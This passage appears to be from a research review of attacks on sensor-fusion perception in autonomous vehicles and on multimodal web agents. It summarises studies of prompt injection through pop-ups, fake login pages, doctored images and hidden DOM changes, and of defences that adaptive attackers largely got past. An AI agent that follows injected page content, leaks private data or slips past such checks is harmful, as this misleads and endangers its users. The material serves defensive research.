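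Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found uneven weighting in systems that fuse cameras with radar. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, they corrupted one sensor at a time in five published models, two that detect objects and three that estimate depth. Strong vertical blurring of the camera image cut detection accuracy by about a quarter and increased the average depth error two- to fivefold. Deleting 70% of the radar points changed both by less than 5%. Blurring an image and deleting radar points are not equivalent kinds of damage, but the difference in effect is large.

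The filtering that makes the models resistant to false radar data may also discard correct data. Zhou and colleagues explain that object detectors of this kind commonly use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match the proposals. False radar points therefore do little harm, but correct ones can't reveal an object that the camera has missed, so the two sensors give the car only one channel for finding objects.

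### One attacker behind two false signals

An attacker can also send separate but matching false signals to the camera and lidar. Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated this in *Cross-Modal Phantom* by adding a false car or pedestrian to both the camera image and the lidar points in 400 recorded street scenes. The detector reported the false object in 85.5% of the scenes (88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians).

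The two signals have no common physical source, but one attacker chooses both, so their agreement does not independently confirm that the object exists. Fusion still makes the attack harder. On a real road, the attacker would need two devices that put the false object in the same place within tens of milliseconds, while the car moves and sunlight weakens the projected image. Khan and Hasan built no such equipment, and their simulation assumes that both signals arrive as planned.

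The 85.5% figure is also weak evidence that agreement fooled the detector. Khan and Hasan report no comparison with the lidar points added alone. Their detector uses PointPillars, a network that Khan and colleagues list among methods for processing lidar data, so the false points may have been mostly responsible for fooling it.

*ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark that simulates adding and removing lidar points in recorded drives, suggests another possible influence. It traces a weakness in lidar detectors of different designs to the common practice of copying objects from a database into other training scenes to create more examples. Khan and Hasan made their false objects in much the same way, from objects in training scenes. If their detector had been trained on pasted objects, that training could have made it more likely to accept theirs. The finding also matters for redundancy, because two lidar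 detectors with different designs can share a weakness if their developers trained them in the same way.

### From a missed detection to a crash

One reason to doubt the more alarming results is that Cao and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the perception system, which an outsider would rarely have for a commercial robotaxi. Keeping that knowledge from attackers gives only partial protection, since toy cars reshaped to defeat one combination of networks also defeated the others about 75% of the time. The two studies used Apollo because its software was publicly available, and they don't establish whether private systems such as Waymo's have the same weaknesses. Neither team attacked a real self-driving car on a road.

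Fooling a detector may also have no effect on the vehicle. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested published attacks that hide stop signs from cameras. The most effective one hid the sign from its detector 71.2% of the time, but none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign in simulated drives at 25 to 35 mph. The attacks worked poorly near the car's braking distance. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and at 15 to 20 metres one typical attack still left the sign visible to the detector in 90% of frames, so the tracking software registered the sign in time. When the team redesigned the attacks to account for the whole vehicle, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points.

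Tests on commercial cars also produced far fewer successes than the original papers. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried known attacks on four models from leading brands. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect, an overall success rate of 6.67% compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One likely reason is that these cars remember a sign, once detected, until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must work every time the car might detect it, whereas a false sign needs to work only once. If the car looks n times and the attack succeeds each time with probability p, independently, then:

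P(sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten looks, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time succeeds on all ten in only 35% of cases, while an attack that creates a false sign 10% of the time succeeds at least once in 65%.

These two studies are good evidence that high success rates against a detector can exaggerate the danger. But they concern single cameras, and successive frames are not independent in the way the formulas assume, because they all show the same object. In Cao and colleagues' simulation, which ran the rest of Apollo's software as well as its detectors, both networks missed the cone in every frame, so the tracking software had no earlier detection to use. A separate emergency brake with its own radar might still stop the car. Cao and colleagues reply that such brakes often fail and that a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision.

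### Detectors that look for inconsistencies

Fusion normally merges readings to get the best estimate, whereas a consistency detector compares them to find signs of an attack. *SoK* (2025), another review of attacks on self-driving cars, lists several such detectors. Shadow-Catcher relies on the empty region that a solid object leaves behind it by blocking the laser, which falsely added points may not leave. ADoPT checks whether lidar points change plausibly over time. PhyScout looks for inconsistencies across space and time.

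*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) uses a similar comparison to check the messages that vehicles send one another. Citing the PhyScout results, it concludes that the comparison works against satellite spoofing that leaves the lidar and radar intact, but not against an attacker who falsifies those sensors too. It proposes hardware that verifies that nobody has altered a sensor's output, or additional sensors that an attacker would have to deceive in a different way. The verification hardware would not have detected Cao and colleagues' cone, because the camera and lidar outputs were unaltered.

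*Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) describes a detector that builds a graph for each sensor of the objects in view and the relations between them, then looks for differences between the graphs. An attacker who adds a pedestrian to one sensor's data would also have to get the pedestrian's relations to nearby cars right in the other sensors' data. According to the paper, this should improve security if attackers can't compromise every sensor consistently, which is the same assumption that supporters of fusion began with.

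The case for such detectors still rests more on their design than on tests against attackers who know about them. Zhou and colleagues recommend consistency checks for camera and radar but did not test any. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) concludes that extra sensors help against random attacks but not against an attacker who knows the sensor and targets it, and that fusion still struggles against coordinated false signals. It also considers comparing measurements with other vehicles, which works only when another vehicle is within radio range. Even a nearby car could miss the same traffic cone if it used the same neural networks.

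## Attacks on agents that see a page as both image and markup, 2024 to 2026

A web agent's screenshot and accessibility tree both derive from the page's markup, unlike a self-driving car's camera and lidar, which measure the street in different ways. Since 2024, several teams have measured what agents do when someone falsifies one or both of these inputs.

### Why agents receive both

Guo, Zhang and colleagues write in *LoginTrap* (2026) that developers combine image and markup because real markup is long and cluttered, while much of an interface's meaning lies in its layout. The combination also helps an agent click in the right place. Zhang, Yu and Yang explain in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2025) that models that could interpret a screenshot were poor at locating a particular button on it. Developers therefore drew numbered tags on the clickable elements and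 supplied the accessibility tree with the screenshot, so that the model could answer with a number.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much adding the tags and the tree to the screenshot helped on 50 easy desktop tasks. Without an attack, GPT-4 Turbo completed 18% of the tasks from the plain screenshot and 52% with the added input. Three of the other four models also improved, while GPT-4o did poorly with or without it. The added input helped models complete tasks, but nothing in the design makes them check one channel against the other.

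### A reviewer that read the same false caption

In 2024 most research on these attacks studied single components of an agent. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) instead represents the whole agent as a graph, with an arrow wherever one component passes output to another. Each arrow is labeled with the largest share of runs in which the attack could still succeed, given what has passed along that arrow. This number falls when a component blocks part of the attack, and it can rise when a new component reads the attacker's material.

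The team wrote 200 tasks for simulated shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. Their attacker is an ordinary seller or poster who can alter one picture, less than 5% of the page's pixels, too subtly for a person to notice. The most successful attack was on agents that also used a separate captioning model to describe pictures, and the attacker knew that model's internals. The attacker's message got into 92% of the captions. An agent running on GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of the tasks, so about two-thirds of the false captions did not lead the agent to do so. With the older GPT-4V, the attack succeeded 67% of the time.

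The agent also had the screenshot, in which the product looked normal, so the caption contradicted the picture. Wu and colleagues first told the model to rely on the picture when the two conflicted, then told it to stop as soon as it detected a conflict. Neither instruction lowered the attack's success rate. A separate step that recaptioned every picture and overrode conflicting text cut the rate to almost zero. However, that step uses the same altered picture, and Wu and colleagues calculate that an attack aimed at it could succeed up to 38% of the time.

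Some agents have an evaluator, a second model that reviews a finished attempt and can trigger another. Wu and colleagues varied which of the two models received a false caption.

| Arrangement | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No evaluator, main model gets the false caption | 31% |
| Evaluator added, only the main model gets the false caption | 25% |
| Evaluator added, both get the false caption | 36% |
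| Evaluator added, only the evaluator gets the false caption | 8% |

An evaluator with an accurate caption rejected some of the hijacked attempts. With the false caption, it approved more of them, rejected some sound attempts, and wrote the attacker's goal into its advice for the next try. Wu and colleagues supplied the accurate caption themselves to isolate the effect. An agent that captions each picture once and gives the result to both models would be in the third row, where the evaluator makes things worse. Results were similar for agents that score several possible actions before choosing one. An unattacked scoring model cut the attack's success rate from 31% to 26%, and an attacked one raised it to 38%.

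### Pop-ups in the picture and the tree

In a study by Zhang, Yu and Yang that first appeared in 2024, the attacker controls a pop-up's image and the alternative text that goes into the accessibility tree, for instance by buying advertising space. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, who also knew the user's request, agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared, and their success at the original tasks fell by 47%. When the attacker had to guess the request, the click rate ranged from 8% to 54%, depending on the agent.

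Zhang and colleagues then kept the image unchanged and emptied the alternative text. The click rate fell from 91.8% to 68.1% on desktop tasks and from 62.1% to 42.9% on web tasks, so falsifying the second channel had added roughly 20 percentage points. They conclude that a successful attack should cover both channels.

This could mean that the agents gave weight to agreement, but two messages in favour of clicking might also persuade more than one, even if the agents never compared them. A matching copy in the tree can also alert agents to an attack instead of reinforcing it. When a different pop-up showed a fake virus warning, an agent with only the screenshot clicked it 90% of the time. Agents that also received the warning as text clicked it 58.3% of the time on the desktop and 1.1% on the web. Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training on text made these agents wary.

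### One attack delivered in four ways

Liu and colleagues' attacks on web agents, mentioned in the first section, provide the clearest evidence on what a second channel contributes. Their agent ran on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, and attempted 125 tasks from MiniWob++, a collection of small practice web pages. The researchers gave the agent invented private data, such as passwords. Another copy of the same model acted as the attacker. It could see the clean page and the task but not the agent's instructions or the private data, and it could add content to the page at every step. An attack succeeded if the agent revealed the private data in one of its actions.

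The attacker used the same method in every condition, changing the DOM and therefore both channels. Liu and colleagues then chose which altered channels reached the agent and replaced the other with a clean copy where necessary. The agent attempted each task eight times, giving 1,000 episodes per condition. Figures after ± are standard errors.

| What the attacker altered | Task completed safely | Private data revealed |
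|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.9% ± 1.5 | not applicable |
| Accessibility tree only | 15.9% ± 1.2 | 24.1% ± 1.4 |
| Screenshot only | 15.6% ± 1.2 | 34.4% ± 1.5 |
| Both | 15.8% ± 1.2 | 35.7% ± 1.5 |

Altering the screenshot alone worked almost as well as altering both the screenshot and the accessibility tree, so a tree with no trace of the attacker's content gave the agent almost no protection. The difference is 1.3 percentage points, with a standard error of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points, so it could easily be chance. Even at the top of the 95% confidence interval, falsifying the tree as well would add less than six points. Liu and colleagues claim that a consistent deception in both channels is "far harder to detect" than a change to one. If the agent had been comparing its channels, both single-channel attacks should have worked much less often than the double attack, because each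 would have left a contradiction for the agent to notice.

The agent used both channels and could be deceived through either. Altering only the tree (second row of the table) led to leaks in 24.1% of episodes and cut safe completions as much as the other attacks did, which rules out the possibility that the agent ignored the tree.

The untouched screenshot seems to have helped more than the untouched tree. Leaks were 11.6 points lower when only the tree was false than when both channels were, a gap far too large to be chance. Liu and colleagues attribute the stronger effect of images to safety training that concentrates on text. That explanation fits the results better than cross-checking does, because an agent that compared its channels should also have benefited from an untouched tree.

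A rough calculation also suggests that the two false channels deceived the agent on mostly the same tasks. If their effects had been independent, the double attack would have succeeded in 1 − (1 − 0.241)(1 − 0.344), or 50%, of episodes, rather than 35.7%. The agent was probably vulnerable to both kinds of deception on some tasks and to neither on others.

The claim about detection therefore has little support as a description of this agent, though it still holds for a system that compares channels. Liu and colleagues never told their agent to compare them, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a model could do so. Other researchers have since tested this comparison as a defence. A count of leaks also doesn't show whether the agent noticed something odd and went ahead anyway.

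The result also comes from one mid-sized model that completed only 37% of simple tasks when nobody was attacking it. In the pop-up study by Zhang, Yu and Yang, the false text in the tree made a much larger difference. Their agents ran on other models, and the attacker wanted a click rather than a password. Zhang and colleagues also left a blank entry in the tree, whereas Liu and colleagues restored a clean one. The added effect of a second false channel evidently depends on the agent and the attack.

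### Training an agent against its attacker

Liu and colleagues went on to train a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, to resist these attacks. The training has three stages:

1. The model imitates a larger one, both as the agent and as the attacker.
2. An "oracle" model that can see the page with and without the attack writes out reasoning for the correct next step. The reasoning discusses only the user's task and never mentions the attack, and the agent learns to reproduce it from the attacked page.
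3. The model plays both roles against itself. The agent earns a reward only if it finishes the task without revealing private data, so refusing to act doesn't pay.

The team then tested the agent on about 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of more realistic websites that it had not trained on.

| Agent | Private data revealed | Task completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.2% ± 4.9 | 6.2% ± 2.4 |
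| Untrained, with a safety prompt | 8.2% ± 2.7 | 3.1% ± 1.7 |
| Trained | 21.4% ± 4.1 | 10.2% ± 3.0 |
| Trained, with a safety prompt | 7.2% ± 2.6 | 8.2% ± 2.7 |

Training roughly halved the leaks, a drop of about three times its standard error. The increase in completed tasks, from 6.2% to 10.2%, is about the size of its standard error and may be due to chance. The evidence is stronger on MiniWob++ tasks left out of the training, where leaks fell from 18.9% to 10.8% and safe completions rose from 14.0% to 25.7%.

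A written safety instruction prevented more leaks than the training did. Liu and colleagues object that it made the agent too cautious to be useful, because completed tasks fell from 6.2% to 3.1%. With about 100 tasks, that is a difference of three tasks, and the same instruction did not reduce completions on MiniWob++. Combining training and instruction looks best, but an agent that completes 8% of its tasks is of little use. Liu and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they blame the small model.

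The attacker in these tests was a fixed model that had not trained against the finished agent. In a separate comparison, an attacker midway through the self-play training succeeded about three times as often as an untrained one, so a determined attacker would probably do better than the one in the table did. The tests also covered only leaks of private data.

The training teaches the agent to keep to its task whatever the page contains, but not to cross-check its inputs. Only the oracle compares a clean page with an attacked one, and the agent has no clean copy when it is in use. Staying on task is useful, but an agent that has learned not to mention attacks may fail to warn its user about one.

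### One picture, a whole page and a button's hidden address

In studies from the second half of 2026, attackers control anything from one picture to a whole page. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the most limited attacker, who can alter one picture, such as a product photo, but not the markup. On 540 tasks in a simulated shop, an agent with a screenshot and an accessibility tree clicked the attacker's product 96.2% of the time. It had picked something else in all 540 when the picture was clean. The average across four agent designs was 91.9%.

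The page's own text was genuine in this attack, though the agent also received captions that another model had generated from the pictures. A defence that compared fresh captions with the agent's reading of the pictures still left the average at 90.5%. There may be no conflict between the channels because, as Han and colleagues explain, the attack changes which product the agent selects and need not change how the picture is described.

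The attacker needed full knowledge of the model, which is realistic only for open models. Pictures designed for one model worked 81% to 94% of the time on closely related models but only 5% to 24% of the time on unrelated ones. Larger pictures worked better, with an average success rate of 97.4% when the picture filled a tenth of the screen and 62.8% when it filled a fiftieth.

In *LoginTrap*, the attacker controls the whole page and the login form it leads to, but does not know the user's task or anything about the agent. Guo and colleagues copied 80 real web pages and added a pop-up that made logging in seem necessary. They gave agents 1,175 ordinary tasks on these pages, along with invented private information. On average across four models, the agents clicked through to the false login page in 93% of tasks and entered the private information in 86%. When the team repeated the attack nine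 times on each page, it succeeded at least once on every page against every model.

The four models were GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most likely to fill in the form once they reached it. Guo and colleagues suggest that these two models' persistence, normally an advantage, helped the attacker because logging in had become one more step to complete.

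Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, compared an agent that saw only screenshots with one that also received a list of the page's clickable elements. Both ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The attacker controlled a harmless-looking pop-up and the page or download behind its button. With no defences in place, the attack succeeded in 92.0% of runs against the screenshot-only agent and 89.3% of runs against the agent with the element list. The list gave little protection, if any. The 2.7-point difference is about one and a half standard errors, and the two agents also differed in how they clicked and how many steps they could take.

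In this case the markup did contain the address behind the button, which was the crucial fact. The screenshot didn't show it, and the list gave only each element's number, role and label. Processing had removed the address from both channels, so comparing them could not have recovered it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 10 defences for the first agent and 11 for the second against an attacker who knew how each defence worked and could revise the pop-up after seeing the defence's response. The attacker's average success rate was about 92% for both agents. One detector, which the team retrained on the original attack pages, blocked every attack on those pages but also raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot-only agent and 77% for the other.

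### Published rates for frontier models

Developers report far lower rates for their strongest models in system cards, which describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic reports in the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 that the model's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder gives figures from that card, and VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

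| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% (57.1% with extra safeguards) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
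| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

The table doesn't show a steady decline on one measure, because the test from Gray Swan, a security company, covers prompt injection in general. The four models given the same test do show real progress. OpenAI also reports improvement, describing GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. A sister model, GPT-6 Sol, scored 97.13% on defense against instructions hidden in outside content, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), which attributes the figure to OpenAI.

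An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost always. The actual figure after 200 was 78.6%, so the attempts were far from independent, and in some scenarios nearly every attack apparently failed. The score of zero on the 129 browser scenarios also has a margin of error. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Real attackers don't sample at random, which is why Anthropic tests its browser extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work.

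Part of the gap between 0% and the roughly 90% in the academic studies comes from differences in the models tested. Those studies attacked small open models or older commercial ones, not Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, and Han and colleagues' attacker had access to the model's internals. Their failure rates can't be assumed to apply to the newest models, whose scores on one set of attacks also don't establish how they would handle a page like those in *LoginTrap*.

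A low rate of successful prompt injection also doesn't show that a model cross-checks its channels. A model can resist injection without comparing channels if it treats everything on a page as information and never as an instruction. It can still be misled by false information. In some of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the attacker only needed the agent to believe the wrong price or colour. An agent that ignores every instruction on a forged City Electric page may still believe the label on the payment button.

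## Tests of cross-checking as a defence for agents, 2026

Most of the agents in the previous section received two channels but were not told to compare them, so their failures are weak evidence of how well a deliberate cross-check would work. In January 2026 Foerster and colleagues tested two such checks on a computer-use agent. A planning model wrote the agent's whole plan before the agent viewed the screen, so a malicious page could not add steps to it.

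The plan still depends on a second model, the perception model, to identify what is on the screen and where to click. If an attacker causes the perception model to give wrong output, the agent may take the wrong branch of a legitimate plan or click the wrong element. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and added the two checks to catch it.

### Two checks on one click

Suppose the plan includes closing a cookie notice, and the perception model returns the coordinates of a button. In the DOM check, a separate model compares those coordinates with the instruction and the DOM, looking for mismatches such as a transparent layer over the button or a location inside an advertisement. In the second-model check, a model from another developer reviews the screenshot, the instruction and the perception model's answer for anything suspicious. If either check raises an alarm, the agent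 stops and gives the user a record of the run.

The perception model was UI-TARS, a small open model from ByteDance. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did the DOM check, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was the reviewer.

Foerster and colleagues trace the idea to N-version programming, which uses separately written programs. They also cite data diversity, which Paul Ammann and John Knight proposed in 1988. Data diversity gives a program the same input in different forms, in the hope that if one form triggers a bug, its output will differ from that of a form that does not. The screenshot and the DOM are roughly two such forms of one page. Comparing them can expose a fault in whatever reads the page, but any falsehood in the page itself will appear in both.

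An attacker with full access to a model can search for small changes to an image that make the model give a chosen answer. Foerster and colleagues hoped cross-checking would catch such images because Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had found in 2024 that images tuned against one vision-language model seldom worked on another. If an altered image misleads UI-TARS, GPT-5 will probably still read the screen correctly and can flag the error. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a best-effort defence without a formal guarantee.

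### What the checks caught

The team measured false alarms on 17 ordinary tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. Eight of the tasks used the Chrome browser. For the attack, the team disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice that led to the attacker's website. European privacy rules make such notices so common that an attacker can expect the agent's plan to include a step for closing one.

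The disguised advertisement came in a static version, for which the advertiser supplies only an image and a link, and an HTML5 version, for which the advertiser also writes markup.

| | DOM check alone | DOM check and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, all tasks | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| False alarms, Chrome tasks | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Attack tested | Static advertisement | HTML5 advertisement |
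| Attack runs flagged | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Tokens used, compared with an undefended agent | 4.99 times | 6.57 times |

The detection figures do not show which setup is better, because each setup faced a different attack. With only ten runs per setup, the 95% confidence intervals are also wide, at 26% to 88% for the DOM check and 19% to 81% for the combination. The combination's lower count of false alarms is probably due to chance, since adding a reviewer cannot remove an alarm that the DOM check has already raised.

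A task counts as a false alarm if it set off a check at least once in five attempts. On the first attempt, the DOM check flagged none of the eight Chrome tasks and the combination flagged two. Every false alarm in Chrome came from mistaking a genuine cookie notice for a fake, and the only other false alarm came from mistaking a spreadsheet cell for a malicious overlay. These errors occurred even though the researchers had instructed both checkers to look specifically for attacks in advertising banners. Broader instructions would cover more attacks but stop more legitimate tasks.

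These figures also give a rough estimate of how much a pass should raise confidence in a page. The DOM check flagged six attacks in ten, so it passed four. Even with no false alarms, a pass would multiply the odds that a page is honest by only 1/0.4, or 2.5. The limit for the combination is 2. With the measured false alarms, the factors fall to about 1.9 for the DOM check and 1.6 for the combination. In the first section's example, where a forger controlled the markup in half of all fakes, agreement could also no more than double the odds.

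The checks were expensive for this amount of evidence. Separating the planner from the screen raised token use to 1.88 times that of the undefended agent, and adding the checks raised it to 6.57 times. The cost of the 17 tasks, with up to five attempts at each, rose from $5.40 to $18.37. Much of this paid for the long instructions that the checkers needed to tell real banners from fake ones.

### The four static advertisements that raised no alarm

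According to the paper's text, the DOM check blocks the attack on static advertisements, but the check flagged only six of the ten runs. The advertising network puts each static advertisement in a standard frame labelled "Advertisement". The advertiser cannot remove the label, so the check can flag any click inside the frame.

Some attacks probably failed before they reached the DOM check. The planner wrote a new plan for each run, and some plans looked for the cookie notice only among elements that the page listed as buttons. A static advertisement can contain a picture of a button but cannot add one to the DOM, so an agent following one of those plans found no notice in the advertisement and never clicked it. Foerster and colleagues do not report how many of the four unflagged runs ended this way. The share of attacks that reached the DOM check and were missed could therefore be anywhere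 from zero, if all four did, to 40%, if none did.

The DOM check fails more clearly when the advertiser can write markup. The advertiser's elements then appear in the DOM as a cookie notice, and the "Advertisement" label disappears. The alarms in five of the ten HTML5 runs therefore probably came from the reviewer, which could see in the screenshot that the notice was inside an advertising banner.

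This failure was partly avoidable, because the DOM that the check received listed only the page's innermost elements. A fuller version might have shown the frame around an advertisement, which belongs to the website or the advertising network. Foerster and colleagues suggest that the agent search only for particular types of element, such as buttons, instead of searching the whole page.

### A false page and a plausible wrong answer

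The attacker wrote the HTML5 advertisement's markup, which produced the fake cookie notice in both the screenshot and the DOM. Both channels matched the page accurately, so a better reader would not have found a disagreement between them, although one with more context could have seen that the notice was in an odd place.

Foerster and colleagues got past the checks in a different way, by altering a banner on a medical information site. Under the plan, UI-TARS had to find the site's natural products database. The banner caused it to choose the link to a particular drug instead, with the explanation that the drug was a natural product. To a person the banner looked like random specks, and the DOM was accurate. Clicking the banner would have aroused suspicion, but the agent did not click it. Neither check raised an alarm, even with settings that favoured security and accepted many false alarms.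 The researchers reported a single demonstration with no success rate, and the attack required full access to UI-TARS.

GPT-5's job was to judge whether UI-TARS's answer fitted the request, and the answer was plausible. The attack could therefore succeed even if GPT-5 read the screenshot perfectly, as it may have. The finding that doctored images seldom transfer between models did not help here, because this image only had to fool UI-TARS.

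The reviewer also differs from a second version in N-version programming, which produces its output without seeing the first version's. A closer imitation would have GPT-5 find the database itself and then compare its location with the agent's. GPT-5 would probably have chosen the right link, and the disagreement would have exposed the attack. However, many web tasks have more than one sensible next click, so this comparison would also stop the agent when nothing was wrong.

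Both checkers date from 2025, and newer models can probably tell real cookie notices from fake ones more often. That would reduce the false alarms and might catch more of the disguised advertisements. It would not help detect a false claim that leaves no sign in either channel.

### Page changes that no screenshot shows

The DOM can also reveal some attacks that a screenshot cannot. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay between an agent's screenshot and its click over ten desktop tasks. The delay, which comes mainly from the model processing the image, averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2. During that time, a malicious program on the same desktop can change what is under the pointer, so the agent clicks something that was not in its screenshot.

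Xu's defence takes another screenshot just before the click and compares it with the one the model used. It examines the area around the click and the rest of the screen separately, and checks for suspicious new windows. This takes less than a tenth of a second.

| Change during the delay | Trials | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Visible notification, dialog or full-screen overlay | 135 | 135 |
| Hidden window that appears over the button | 45 | 45 |
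| Change to the web page that leaves its appearance intact | 45 | 1 |

In the last row, the agent clicked "Place Order" on a checkout page and the browser sent the form to the attacker. The comparison stopped one of these clicks, which Xu attributes to browser animation rather than the attack. The defence raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but with so few trials the true false-alarm rate could be about one in ten.

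Both screenshots were accurate, and they matched because the attack had changed the DOM without changing any pixels. Comparing the DOM at the time of the screenshot with the DOM at the time of the click could have revealed the change. In this attack the DOM contained information that the screenshot lacked, whereas in the disguised advertisement both contained the same false notice.

Xu proposed adding a fingerprint of the DOM to the defence but did not test one. An earlier browser defence, *Atomicity for Agents*, monitors the DOM and page layout during the delay. Xu points out that it cannot detect another program's window placed over the browser, whereas the screenshot comparison can. Using both methods would cover more attacks than either alone.

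A DOM comparison that used a strict fingerprint would block many legitimate clicks, because ordinary pages change constantly as advertisements load and timers count down. Xu's attacker can already run software on the user's desktop. A malicious browser extension that can alter the page might be able to alter the agent's copy of the DOM, which would defeat this comparison too.

### SnapGuard looks for two signs in one screenshot

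Some defences check only the screenshot, partly because many agents receive nothing else. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines two tests of the screenshot. One measures how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel, and its score is the variance of these changes over the whole image. An ordinary page, full of text and photographs, has sharp edges in some places and flat areas in others, so its score is high. Du and colleagues found that pages with injected content tend to be smoother, so SnapGuard treats a low score as suspicious.

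In the other test, SnapGuard runs OCR on the screenshot twice, once unaltered and once with the near-white areas inverted. Inverting them can reveal text that is otherwise too faint to read. SnapGuard then searches the combined text for phrases that push the reader to act, such as requests for passwords or invitations to follow a link.

The team tested SnapGuard on 2,185 malicious images from eight kinds of attack and 948 harmless ones. It caught an average of 66% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 9% of the harmless images. GPT-4o, prompted to look for attacks, caught 55% and raised no false alarms. SnapGuard scored 0.75 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and GPT-4o scored 0.71. SnapGuard was also faster, taking 1.81 seconds per image compared with 14.50 for GPT-4o. A user who dislikes interruptions might still prefer GPT-4o.

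The two tests complement each other, since detection fell from 66% to 49% when Du and colleagues removed the brightness test. But both depend on the same pixels. They can find faint text or an unusual layout, which are signs of tampering, but they can't determine where a link leads or whether a normal-looking notice is true. Detection ranged from 82% for one set of visible injections to 13% for one set of subtly altered screenshots.

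### Defences against an attacker who adapts

The November 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested SnapGuard and other defences against a fixed attack and an adaptive attacker who knew about the defence. The fixed attack used the same pop-ups, with harmful addresses behind their buttons, against every defence. The adaptive attacker had no access to a defence's internals but could try up to ten versions of each page.

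The table gives the share of runs in which each agent did what the attacker wanted, first for the agent with a list of the page's elements and then for the screenshot-only agent.

| Defence | With element list: fixed attack | With element list: adaptive attack | Screenshot only: fixed attack | Screenshot only: adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not applicable | 92.0% | not applicable |
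| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples of resisting attacks | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |

SnapGuard appeared to be by far the best defence against the fixed attack. Nearly all its alarms came from the brightness test, and with the first agent they depended partly on plain borders that made the screenshots smoother. The alarms were therefore triggered by the pages' appearance rather than the harmful addresses. When the attacker changed that appearance, SnapGuard still provided some protection, but much less.

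Against an older set of pop-ups that openly stated the malicious request, SnapGuard, DeAction and two versions of WARD each cut the attack success rate on the agent with the element list from 35.1% to zero. Hiding the request raised that rate to 87.0% for WARD-2B, even before the attacker adapted.

DeAction is the closest of these defences to Foerster and colleagues' reviewer, because a second model assesses each proposed action. In this benchmark, the agent and the second model were both Qwen3-VL-8B. They presumably shared many weaknesses, so the result may understate what a reviewer from another developer could do.

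DeAction nevertheless protected the first agent best against the adaptive attacker. It was most effective when the page asked for permissions, because granting them had little to do with the user's task. Those attacks succeeded only 43.3% of the time. The attacker wrote the page but not the user's request, so comparing an action with that request gave DeAction information from outside the page. But DeAction stopped the first agent in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages, compared with 5 of 60 for the screenshot-only agent. None of the other detectors raised an alarm in those runs.

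Ten attempts per page is a modest budget, and a more persistent attacker might do better.

### When different models make the same mistake

How much a second model adds depends on how often it makes the same mistake as the first. Let p be the chance that an attack deceives the first model, and t the chance that an attack which does so also deceives the second. If the two models answer separately and the agent stops whenever they disagree, then at most:

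P(attack gets through) = pt

With p at 90%, the attack gets through 9% of the time if t is 10%, but 81% of the time if t is 90%. The available evidence suggests t can be near 10% or near 90%, depending on the attack.

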